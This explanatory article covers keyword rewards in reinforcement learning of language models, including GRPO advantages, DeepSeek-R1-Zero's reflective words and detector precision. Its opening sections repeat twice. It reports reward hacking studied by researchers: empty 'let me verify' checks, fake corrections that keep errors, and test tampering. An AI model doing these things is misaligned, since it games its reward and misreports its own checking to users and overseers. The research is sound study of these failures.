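# Rewarding Reasoning by Keywords: How Phrase-Based Rewards Shape Language Models in Reinforcement Learning, and How They Are Gamed

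## What is a keyword reward, and why train a model with one?

A keyword reward is a part of a training signal that rewards a language model for writing particular words, phrases or tags. A typical phrase is "let me verify", which a designer rewards in the hope that a model that writes it more often will also check its work more often. A short program, the detector, searches each answer for the chosen text, the cue, and adds a bonus to the answer's score when it finds a match. The detector checks only the wording, so the answer gets the bonus whether or not the model also did what the cue normally announces, which is the target behaviour the designer wants.

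### Training on tasks a program can check

Language models produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. They tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Users first got models to do it with simple prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to do it through reinforcement learning.

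In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. For a language model, one trial is one complete answer, called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, a program can score the answers, a set-up known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines it as using a rule-based verifier to compare each output with a reference and return a number, without a model of human preferences.

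## What is a keyword reward, and why train a model with one?

A keyword reward is a part of a training signal that rewards a language model for writing particular words, phrases or tags. A short program, the detector, searches each answer for the chosen text, the cue, and adds a bonus to the answer's score when it finds a match. The designer picks a cue that normally signals the behaviour they want, called the target behaviour. A typical cue is "let me verify", chosen in the hope that a model that writes it more often will also check its work more often. The detector only matches text, so it cannot determine whether the model did the checking.

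### Training on tasks a program can check

Language models produce text one small piece, or token, at a time, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. At first, users prompted models to do it with simple phrases like "Let's think step by step". Developers now also train models to do it through reinforcement learning.

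Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a numerical score called a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. For a language model, each trial is one complete answer, called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, a program can score the answers, and this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines it as using a rule-based verifier, which compares each output with a reference and returns a number, without a model of human preferences. The verifier might run unit tests on code or compare a number with the known solution. A reward for a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning, is called an outcome reward.

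Many of these training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same question, scores each one and compares each score with the group's average. The result of that comparison is called the rollout's advantage. Training then makes the text of above-average rollouts more probable and the text of below-average rollouts less probable.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and one rollout ends in 408, which is right, while another ends in 418. The outcome reward scores the first higher. Because a correctness reward gives every token in a response the same reward (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, 2025), the update favours the whole of the correct rollout, including any clumsy or irrelevant sentences in it.

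### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the word "wait"

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first models to use this kind of training successfully, and notes that the rest of the industry soon made it a priority. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's training method. Its account of a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is the part most relevant to keyword rewards. The researchers applied GRPO directly to a base model, with 16 rollouts per question, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples.

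The reward had two parts of equal weight. An accuracy reward was given for a correct answer, and a format reward for placing the reasoning between an opening and a closing "think" tag. The researchers constrained only the layout so they could observe how the reasoning developed without pressure on its content. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a near copy of the prompt that requested this layout.

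DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a neural reward model, a second network trained to predict how good an answer is. Its researchers had observed that models tend to exploit such networks during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the networks takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. When they trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. For R1 itself, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage.

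The argument for rules applies poorly to phrase detectors, even though this preference for rules makes them look attractive. A model can satisfy a rule that checks for "let me verify" by writing those three words without verifying anything, whereas a rule that checks for 408 requires it to produce 408.

Such words first came to look valuable because of a passage from the middle of R1-Zero's training. While working on an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment" for the researchers as well. DeepSeek also asked three experts to list reflective words, merged their lists into ten words ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check") and counted them throughout training.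 The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

R1-Zero was not rewarded for using any of these words. They became more common as accuracy improved, so it is fair to suspect a connection, but the counts are weaker evidence than the passage. "But" and "however" appear in almost any argumentative prose. The answers also grew much longer, and longer answers contain more of every common word. The spikes in "wait" fall close to step 8,200, when the researchers raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both performance and response length jumped. The model's pretraining data also already contained a good deal of mathematical and programming text with worked reasoning.

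Other papers counted reflective words all the same. *SRPO* (2025) labelled any response containing phrases such as "recheck", "wait" or "another approach" an "aha response", and interpreted the growing frequency of reflection as a sign that the model was learning to verify itself. It also showed cases in which the model wrote program code to test its own result, which is better evidence of self-verification. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) uses a similar word count to measure general reflection. A word count used as a measure can easily be turned into a reward, and *REA-RL* (2025) did this with a reward based on the density of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but".

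### Why designers pay for wording

The main complaint about outcome rewards is that they carry little information. For the rollout that ends in 418, the reward indicates that the answer is wrong, but not whether the model multiplied wrongly, added wrongly or copied a digit wrongly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such feedback as too sparse to refine intermediate steps effectively. The problem is worse on a hard question, because if all 16 rollouts are wrong, correctness alone cannot rank them. A designer who wants the run to make progress will then look for something else to score.

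Some rewards capture more about a model's reasoning than keywords do, but they take more work to build or more compute to run. A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning, but as Liu and colleagues explain, building one requires reliable step-level labels and a workable definition of a step. Another option is to have a strong language model read each rollout. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge such as GPT-4o to score the quality of each response's reflection from 0 to 10, which requires a call to a large model for every rollout in the run. A phrase detector needs only a few lines of code and very little compute, and it always gives the same result for the same text.

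Designers also reward surface features because people have to read the output. DeepSeek justified its format reward partly by saying that tags mark off the reasoning and make it easier to interpret and analyse. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. When they tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The researchers accepted the loss because the output was easier to read.

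The language reward also scores surface text, but it works because the designer wanted text in one language, and the share of words in that language measures this almost exactly. The phrase "let me verify" is a looser measure of what its designer wants.

### The kinds of cue

Published recipes mostly pay for layout tags, step markers or self-verification wording.

Layout tags divide an answer into regions, usually one for reasoning and one for the result. R1-Zero's format reward is for tags like these, and small-model recipes have elaborated on it. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), the reward for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gives 2.0 for a correct answer. It also gives 0.5 each for a full set of tags, the expected structure, and the presence of a numeric answer, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. A correctly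 formatted rollout that ends in the wrong answer, 418, would therefore collect 1.7 of a possible 3.7, and its reasoning block could contain almost anything. *Datarus-R1* (2025), a model for data analysis, uses fixed bonuses for the presence of certain tags. The largest, 0.8, is for the tag that opens a thought because, according to a comment in the code, "reasoning is critical".

Step markers are words and formatting that mark the steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Step 1:", numbered lists and "therefore". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains one of the simplest possible rewards for them. Its sample code gives 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.3 for a final answer that the program can extract, and 0.2 if the text contains "Step" or "Therefore". The match is case-sensitive, so a lower-case "therefore" gets nothing, while a rollout that reads "Therefore, the final answer: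 418" gets 0.5 when 418 is wrong.

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used a more careful version in *CLR-voyance*, where they trained models to support decisions about hospital patients. Their optional step reward is min(1, k/3), where k is the number of step markers, bullet points and transition words inside the reasoning block. Three markers earn the full reward, so it gives the model no incentive to add more. The researchers used the step reward to stabilise early training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found it useful there, but not at 8 billion. Their main reward came from a language model that graded each answer against a rubric written for that patient.

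Self-verification wording includes "wait", "let me verify", "double check" and similar phrases. The target behaviour is recomputing a result and revising it if it is wrong. Of the cues in this group, this wording is the furthest from its target. A pair of tags is already the layout the designer asked for, and a numbered list is at least a list, but "let me verify" only announces a check that the model must still do separately.

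### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies, a policy being a rule for how the system behaves. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one function and J₂(π) for the total under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

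J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy (the reward the designer uses) ranks the policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 despite doing twice as much of what the owner wanted.

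The same test works on a keyword reward. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and the phrase "let me verify" adds 0.2. One policy writes the phrase without checking its answer, and another checks without writing the phrase. If checking raises accuracy by less than 20 percentage points, the first policy gets a higher average reward. A designer who cares about correct answers would prefer the second, so the keyword reward is hackable. A policy that does both would score higher than either, but training has to find it first.

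Almost any pair of reward functions is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Their definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, not that training would find that change. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could earn reward by tampering with the tests. They counted a rollout as a hack when it passed the tests without solving the puzzle. Only two of the eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning was the only further training. The loophole was in program code, so the ratio is weak evidence about phrase-based rewards, but the result shows that models don't always learn to use an available exploit.

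None of this requires intent, because the definition depends only on scores, not on what the system wants or knows. GRPO raises the probability of whatever text appeared in above-average rollouts, so if "let me verify" appeared in them, the phrase becomes more common. Dharna and colleagues write that such methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted".

Definitions of reward hacking vary. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter one, under which a model has hacked its reward only if its true reward falls below that of a base policy. If accuracy is all that counts, a model that picks up a habit of empty phrases while its accuracy stays level has arguably not hacked its reward by this definition. It still has in the broader sense, because the bonus was meant to encourage actual checking.

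### Words, checks and answers

"The model verified its answer" can mean that the words of a check appeared, that the model carried out a check, or that the check affected the answer. These come apart easily. Take a model that has just written 17 × 24 = 418 and continues in one of four ways:

| Continuation | Cue appears | Check carried out | Check affects answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me verify. Yes, 418 is correct." | Yes | No | No |
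| "Let me verify. 340 + 68 = 408." The final answer is still 418. | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Let me verify. 340 + 68 = 408, so the answer is 408." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "340 + 68 = 408, so the answer is 408." | No | Yes | Yes |

The top row is an empty check, meaning text that announces a check without doing one. A detector for the phrase "let me verify" gives it the same reward as the genuine correction two rows down, and gives no reward to the silent correction in the bottom row.

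A check that leaves the answer unchanged is still a real check, provided that a different result would have changed the answer. For example, the model could have started with 408 and confirmed it by recomputing 340 + 68. Wang and colleagues likewise call reflection effective when it finds and corrects an error or confirms that the reasoning is right, and superficial when it leads to no meaningful revision or improvement.

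However, their measurement is coarser than their definition. The Effective Reflection Ratio is the share of reflection keywords that occur in correct responses. If 408 is the right answer, "408. Let me verify. Yes, 408 is correct" counts as effective reflection even though the model recomputed nothing. A careful check lowers the ratio if the response later fails for some other reason.

Outcome rewards can also fail to distinguish an empty check from a real one. When the first answer is 418, an outcome reward does distinguish them, because only the real check leads to the correct answer, 408. When the first answer is already 408, both versions end in the right number and contain the phrase, so they earn the same reward, and the empty check is shorter.

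## Do the rewarded words track real checking to begin with?

A keyword reward treats a cue as a stand-in for the target behaviour. Whether that is reasonable at the start of training depends on how the detector identifies cues and on what models do when they write these words without being rewarded for it. Several teams have studied models that were never trained on a keyword reward, and in most of those models the words were a weak guide to checking.

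### Building a detector

The simplest detector searches the text for words on a list. A plain search for "wait" also matches "waiter" and "awaits", so a designer can write the entries as regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. The pattern `\bwait\b` matches only the whole word, and `re-?check` matches both "recheck" and "re-check". A stricter pattern might accept "wait" only at the start of a sentence and before a comma, so it would skip the "wait" in a word problem where passengers wait for a bus.

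The designer then has to turn matches into a number. A presence rule scores 1 if the text contains any match, a count rule scores 1 for every match, and a density rule counts matches per hundred words or tokens. A 200-word answer that contains "wait" four times has a presence score of 1, a count of 4 and a density of 2 per hundred words. Lengthening the answer to 400 words at the same rate raises only the count, to 8, while cutting it to 100 words and keeping all four "waits" raises only the density, to 4. *REA-RL* uses density, the textbook reward for "Step" and "Therefore" uses presence, and the step reward in *CLR-voyance* is a count with a cap.

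Any detector can raise false alarms, which are matches where the model did no checking, and can miss real checks. False alarms lower its precision, the share of matches that are real checks. Missed checks lower its recall, the share of real checks that it matches. In the previous section's four continuations of 17 × 24 = 418, a detector for "let me verify" matches three, two of which contain a recomputation. It misses the silent correction, which is also a real check, so its precision and recall are both two thirds.

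### Two lists that disagree about "wait"

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for self-reflection using a list of 17 terms. The list contains "recheck", "rethink", "reconsider", "reexamine" and "reevaluate", each with and without a hyphen; "check", "think", "consider", "evaluate" and "examine", each followed by "again"; and "try again" and "wait". They searched for these terms in a model's solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, a method known as distillation.

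"Wait" made up about 97.2% of the matches, so the other 16 terms hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues take this frequency as a sign that the word reliably indicates reflection, but the model could say "wait" so often either because it keeps reconsidering its work or because it has picked up a verbal habit from R1. Telling which is true would require reading what follows each "wait".

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, instead left out "wait" and "try again" because both often caused false alarms. They kept 15 phrases that more clearly signal a second look, such as "double-check", "reconsider", "verify again" and "go over the steps". Their list would miss at least 97% of the matches the other team found.

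Part of the disagreement comes from the models, because the same word can be a better indicator of real checking in one model than in another. Liu and colleagues mainly studied base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining and often drift off topic. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base breaks off from a problem about Pascal's triangle with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking."

Even the stricter list produces false positives. One question asked for the first multiple of 23 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 89. The response described trying a value of *k* and, if it fails, increasing *k* and checking again. The list matched "check again", although the phrase was part of the instructions for a first attempt.

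The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each response to find reflection that didn't use set phrases. But GPT-4o-mini mislabelled some ordinary search as self-reflection. For example, one model was looking for the greatest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It tried 496, rejected it because it is not divisible by 3, and moved on to 492. The researchers therefore used each method to screen the other's results. This removes some false positives, but if a response has to pass both tests, any check that doesn't use a phrase on the word list is missed again.

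A phrase list built for one family of models may also work poorly for another. Liu and colleagues examined 40,000 responses per model and found that Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama models often used "think again". "Re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses.

The base rate, or how often a model produces a cue before training rewards it, varies even more. Zhu and colleagues detected reflection in about 0.6% of responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and in nearly all responses from its distilled counterpart. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's training amplified an existing behavior.

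### Are answers with reflective words more often right?

If the words accompanied useful checking, one might expect responses containing them to be more accurate. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, tested this on 1,560 mathematics problems from five benchmarks, with one response per problem. Their list of 15 phrases is nearly identical to that of Liu and colleagues and also omits "wait". The table gives their results at a low sampling temperature, which makes the output less random. The response counts are calculated from the published percentages.

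| Model | Responses with a reflective phrase | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 30 | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 37 | 13.5% | 29.4% |
| Oat-Zero-7B (reinforcement learning) | 25 | 16.0% | 54.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,080 | 42.0% | 14.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,055 | 56.2% | 22.8% |

In the base models and the models trained with reinforcement learning, responses with a reflective phrase were much less accurate than those without one. But this difference is based on very few responses; the 10.0% in the first row, for example, is three correct answers out of 30. The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used the phrases in about two thirds of their responses, and those responses were far more accurate than the rest.

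Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the reasoning that the distilled models imitated. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 long worked solutions, some of which contained reflection. Accuracy in responses with a reflective phrase rose from 10% to 27%, close to the 28% for responses without one. This supports their explanation, since a small set of good solutions almost removed the gap.

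The distilled models' large advantage may have a simpler explanation, however. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 61% on MATH500 in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, but 84% in Zhu and colleagues', which allowed more than 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues measured 52% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 77% with 8,000. The 61% score therefore suggests that Zhang and colleagues' evaluation cut off many long solutions. Reasoning models often double-check after they reach an answer, so a solution cut off before the answer would be wrong and would also lack the phrase. Some of the 28-point difference could then be due to whether solutions were finished.

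Liu and colleagues made a more careful comparison using R1-Zero itself. They selected MATH questions on which at least one of eight responses contained self-reflection. For each question, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

This is weak evidence that reflection improves accuracy, but it isn't evidence that reflection reduces it. The reflective responses were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions, and the rest include ties. For example, if R1-Zero always answers a question correctly, responses with and without reflection both score 100%. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection could help a model explore during training even if it adds little to the finished model's accuracy.

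### What models do after they write the words

Accuracy is an indirect measure of checking. It is more direct to read the text that follows a stated check and see whether anything changes.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, often reach an answer and then add a further round of verification. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the models' answers before and after this round. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, but only by changing their formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the added text repeated earlier reasoning. Chen and colleagues used 62 uncorrected wrong answers from the two models in a later experiment, so there were at least that many.

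The same team also labelled 277,534 reasoning steps by function, almost all from DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions. They labelled 9,841 themselves and used Gemini-2.5-Flash for the rest. The two sets of labels agreed well overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over categories, kappa fell to 0.59 because the rare types of reflection were harder to label. Reflection accounted for about 23% of the steps in correct solutions and 22% in incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most reflection involved reviewing the work for errors, and the models seldom worked out why an attempt had failed.

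These results may not hold for newer models. When Chen and colleagues applied the same labels to MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model, this kind of self-monitoring was more common in correct solutions.

Checks in the middle of a solution also usually find no error. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks, with 1,620 solutions per model. They split each solution into steps and had GPT-5 pick out the reflective ones, often around a third of all steps. GPT-5 then sorted these into "rethinks", where the model changes its approach, and "rechecks", where it tests an earlier result. About 85–95% of the rechecks were confirmatory: they found no error and changed nothing.

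A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 54 corrective rechecks and 428 confirmatory ones, so about 11% of rechecks corrected an error. The share may depend on the problems. Long and colleagues' separate collection of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems had about three that corrected an error for every seven that did not.

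GPT-5 labelled a step as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, so recomputing 340 + 68 without comment would not count. The labelling instructions also classed a recheck as confirmatory if it missed a real error or tested the wrong thing. The 85–95% figure therefore combines sound checks of correct results with failed checks of incorrect ones.

A model can admit an error explicitly without correcting it. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on mathematics and science problems to point out an error made early in a solution. It distinguishes true corrections, in which the model found and repaired the error, from "fake corrections", in which the model edited the wording but continued with the same faulty logic.

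Reasoning models often work through a problem again after reaching a first solution, and true corrections were much less common in these later solutions. When told of a mistake in a first solution, the model truly corrected it 67.1% of the time and wrote a fake correction 32.4% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of the corrections were fake and the model refused to correct the error in another 31.1% of cases, leaving about 5% that were true. These rates show that a model can write the text of a correction and keep the error, but they don't measure how often it writes fake corrections when it checks its work unprompted.

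Jiang and colleagues also compared final answers across successive solutions to the same problem, using five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least one solution was wrong, later solutions turned a wrong answer into a right one 0.9–7.1% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 13.0–21.2% of the time. A later solution is a new attempt as well as a check, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reflective words than the experiment with inserted prompts.

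### Does reflection hurt, or do hard problems cause it?

A model may be more likely to write "let me double-check" when a problem is hard, and models are less accurate on hard problems anyway. The phrase would then appear beside wrong answers even if the checking helped, so the table of accuracies doesn't show that reflection makes models worse.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and checking improves its accuracy on both. It writes the phrase on 100 of the easy problems and 600 of the hard ones.

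| Problems | Correct with the phrase | Correct without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All | 275 of 700 (39%) | 890 of 1,300 (68%) |

Responses with the phrase are more accurate in each row but 29 percentage points less accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues pooled problems ranging from routine exercises to olympiad questions, so their comparison could be distorted in the same way.

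Long and colleagues' results seem to contradict this account. In all four of their models, reflective steps made up the largest share of the solution on MATH500, which is easier than AIME. The discrepancy may arise because they measured density, as a share of steps, while Zhang and colleagues measured presence. Qwen3-8B used about 14,600 tokens per solution on AIME 2024 and about 4,900 on MATH500. A solution three times as long can contain more reflective steps in total even if their share is somewhat lower, and any given phrase has more chances to appear at least once. Harder problems can therefore have higher presence or count scores but lower density.

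Liu and colleagues compare attempts at the same question, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences between attempts. If R1-Zero makes a mistake that produces an odd-looking result, that attempt is more likely both to contain "recheck" and to end in a wrong answer. The mistake came before the reflection, which may have rescued some attempts that would otherwise have failed.

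The high share of confirmatory rechecks also doesn't show, on its own, whether a model checks well. A model that gets 5–15% of its intermediate results wrong the first time and checks them all perfectly would confirm 85–95% of them, and it could not have known in advance which checks to skip. A model that writes "yes, that's correct" after everything could produce the same rate.

Experiments that change how much a model checks give better evidence. Long and colleagues used a small classifier to spot the start of each recheck, then inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the solutions by 11–13% but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model, so some of the rechecks evidently helped.

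The researchers then suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Solutions were still 8–9% shorter, and average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. Most of the rechecks were redundant, and a minority provided most of the benefit.

Zhu and colleagues changed the model's internal activity. They averaged the activations just before "wait", subtracted the average at matching tokens that led to no reflection, and strengthened or weakened the resulting pattern while the model worked. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, strengthening it raised accuracy on MATH500 from 84.1% to 87.4%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 83.2%. The strengthened model also wrote about twice as much, so extra reasoning of any kind could explain part of the gain.

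Making Llama 3.1 8B continue by inserting the word "wait" after a first short attempt lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 44.0% to 40.1%. Strengthening the internal pattern that normally comes before "wait" instead raised accuracy to 57.7%.

Two further experiments began with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues appended "Wait!", "Hmm" or one of two short sentences to each wrong answer and let the model continue. At the low temperature, most models corrected fewer than 6% of their errors, and the best result, from the larger distilled model, was 11%. Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ fuller instructions, with examples, to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust their strategy on their 62 uncorrected answers. The models then fixed 43 of them.

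The second result shows that the models could correct many errors their own checks had missed, though they might have fixed some of them by trying again without any advice. Both teams used only wrong answers, so neither experiment could measure how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones when given the same prompts.

### Why an accurate detector can stop being accurate

Suppose a designer finds a better cue than any of these, and an audit shows that nine in ten matches are followed by a real check. That precision describes the text the model writes before training. Rewarding the phrase changes when the model uses it, so the precision can change too.

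Zhu and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests why a cue can be informative at first. They took reasoning from the distilled model, stopped it just before a reflective word, and had Qwen2.5-1.5B continue. It produced reflection in 18.6% of these cases, compared with 0.6% when it solved problems on its own, so its use of the words evidently depended on the preceding reasoning. A word that appears mainly where the reasoning gives reason to recheck carries some information about the model's situation.

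A keyword reward weakens the link between a checking word and the need for a check, because the model earns the reward for using the word even when the problem gives no reason for doubt or the check is empty. If training makes the word common everywhere, it no longer indicates where a check is needed.

Let *r* be the share of responses in which the cue comes with a real check, and *e* the share in which it comes with an empty one. If each response contains the cue at most once, precision is

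*r* / (*r* + *e*).

Suppose that before training, 50 of 1,000 responses contain the cue, 45 with a real check and 5 with an empty one, so precision is 90%. After training, 900 of 1,000 responses contain it. Even if the number of real checks has doubled to 90, the other 810 are empty and precision has fallen to 10%, although the detector's rule has not changed. An audit of the original 50 responses could not have revealed the problem, because the model had not yet written most of the empty checks that would later earn the reward.

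## How can a small bonus for a phrase steer training?

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and writing "let me verify" adds 0.1, the phrase can still have much more than a tenth as much influence as correctness under GRPO. This is because GRPO rescales the differences between rewards within each group of rollouts, and sometimes the bonus is the only difference.

### From rewards to advantages

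If a group of G rollouts earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

The standard deviation, std, measures how far the group's rewards spread around their mean. Dividing by it puts every group's advantages on a similar scale. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group doesn't affect what the model learns.

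If eight rollouts all reach the right answer and two of them contain "let me verify", those two get a reward of 1.1 and the other six get 1.0. The mean is then 1.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0433. The rollouts with the phrase have an advantage of 0.075 / 0.0433 = +1.73, and the others have −0.025 / 0.0433 = −0.58. Without the bonus, all eight advantages would be zero.

Cutting the bonus to 0.01 doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean both shrink tenfold. The advantages are also the same if all eight answers are wrong, since the rewards are then 0.1 and 0 instead of 1.1 and 1.0. Training then makes two wrong answers more probable because they contain the phrase. The same arithmetic applies to words unrelated to the task, such as "silver", which the AI company Prime Intellect secretly rewarded in its experiments.

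In a uniform group, where the answers are all right or all wrong, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it contains the phrase and on the share *p* of rollouts that do. The advantage is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) with the phrase and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) without it. If one rollout in eight contains the phrase, its advantage is +2.65. If seven do, each gets only +0.38, and the one without it gets −2.65.

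Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived this cancellation for a different kind of bonus. They rewarded answers that agreed with the group's majority and added a small score based on the model's confidence, or on how its uncertainty varied over the answer. They multiplied this score by 0.1 and limited its effect on the reward to 0.05 in either direction. When every answer in a group agrees, the advantage is

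Aᵢ = (bᵢ − b̄) / (s + ε/λ),

where bᵢ is the rollout's score, b̄ and s are the scores' mean and standard deviation, λ is the multiplier of 0.1, and ε is a constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. The multiplier appears only beside ε, so it has almost no effect. With the same constant, the bonus for "let me verify" would have to shrink to about two millionths before its advantages halved.

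Gwak and Ritter point out that such a bonus can create a training signal in groups that would otherwise have none, and that a group can agree on a wrong answer. They caution that an advantage doesn't directly determine how much the model changes, because several other parts of the algorithm also affect this. Their code calculates the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54 in the example above.

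### How the advantage reaches the phrase

A positive advantage reinforces the whole rollout, including the arithmetic around the phrase. Over many groups, most of that surrounding text appears in rollouts both with and without the bonus, so the bonus's effects on it tend to cancel. The phrase appears only in rollouts that earn the bonus, so the effects on it add up.

The original form of GRPO also averages the update over each rollout's tokens. Liu and colleagues show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this gives shorter answers a larger update per token when the advantage is positive. Suppose an answer with an empty check has 100 tokens, an answer with a real recomputation has 200, and both have an advantage of +1.73. Each token of the shorter answer gets twice the weight in the update, which favours the empty check even though both answers earn the same reward.

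### Groups with right and wrong answers

The bonus has much less influence when correctness also varies. Suppose four of the eight answers are right and four are wrong, and the phrase appears in two of each. Two rollouts then receive each of the rewards 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. The table compares the resulting advantages with those in the uniform groups.

| Group of eight | Right, with phrase | Right, without | Wrong, with phrase | Wrong, without |
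|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right, phrase in two | +1.73 | −0.58 | – | – |
| All wrong, phrase in two | – | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Half right, phrase in half of each | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

In the mixed group, the phrase changes an advantage by about 0.20, compared with 2.31 in the uniform groups. The size of the bonus also matters in the mixed group, where a bonus of 0.01 would change the advantage by only 0.02.

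*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. The variance of a summed reward, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the sum of the variances of its parts plus terms for how the parts vary together. In the mixed group, correctness contributes 0.25 and the phrase 0.0025, and the two are uncorrelated, so correctness accounts for 99% of the variance and sets the scale. In a uniform group, correctness contributes nothing, so the phrase alone sets the scale.

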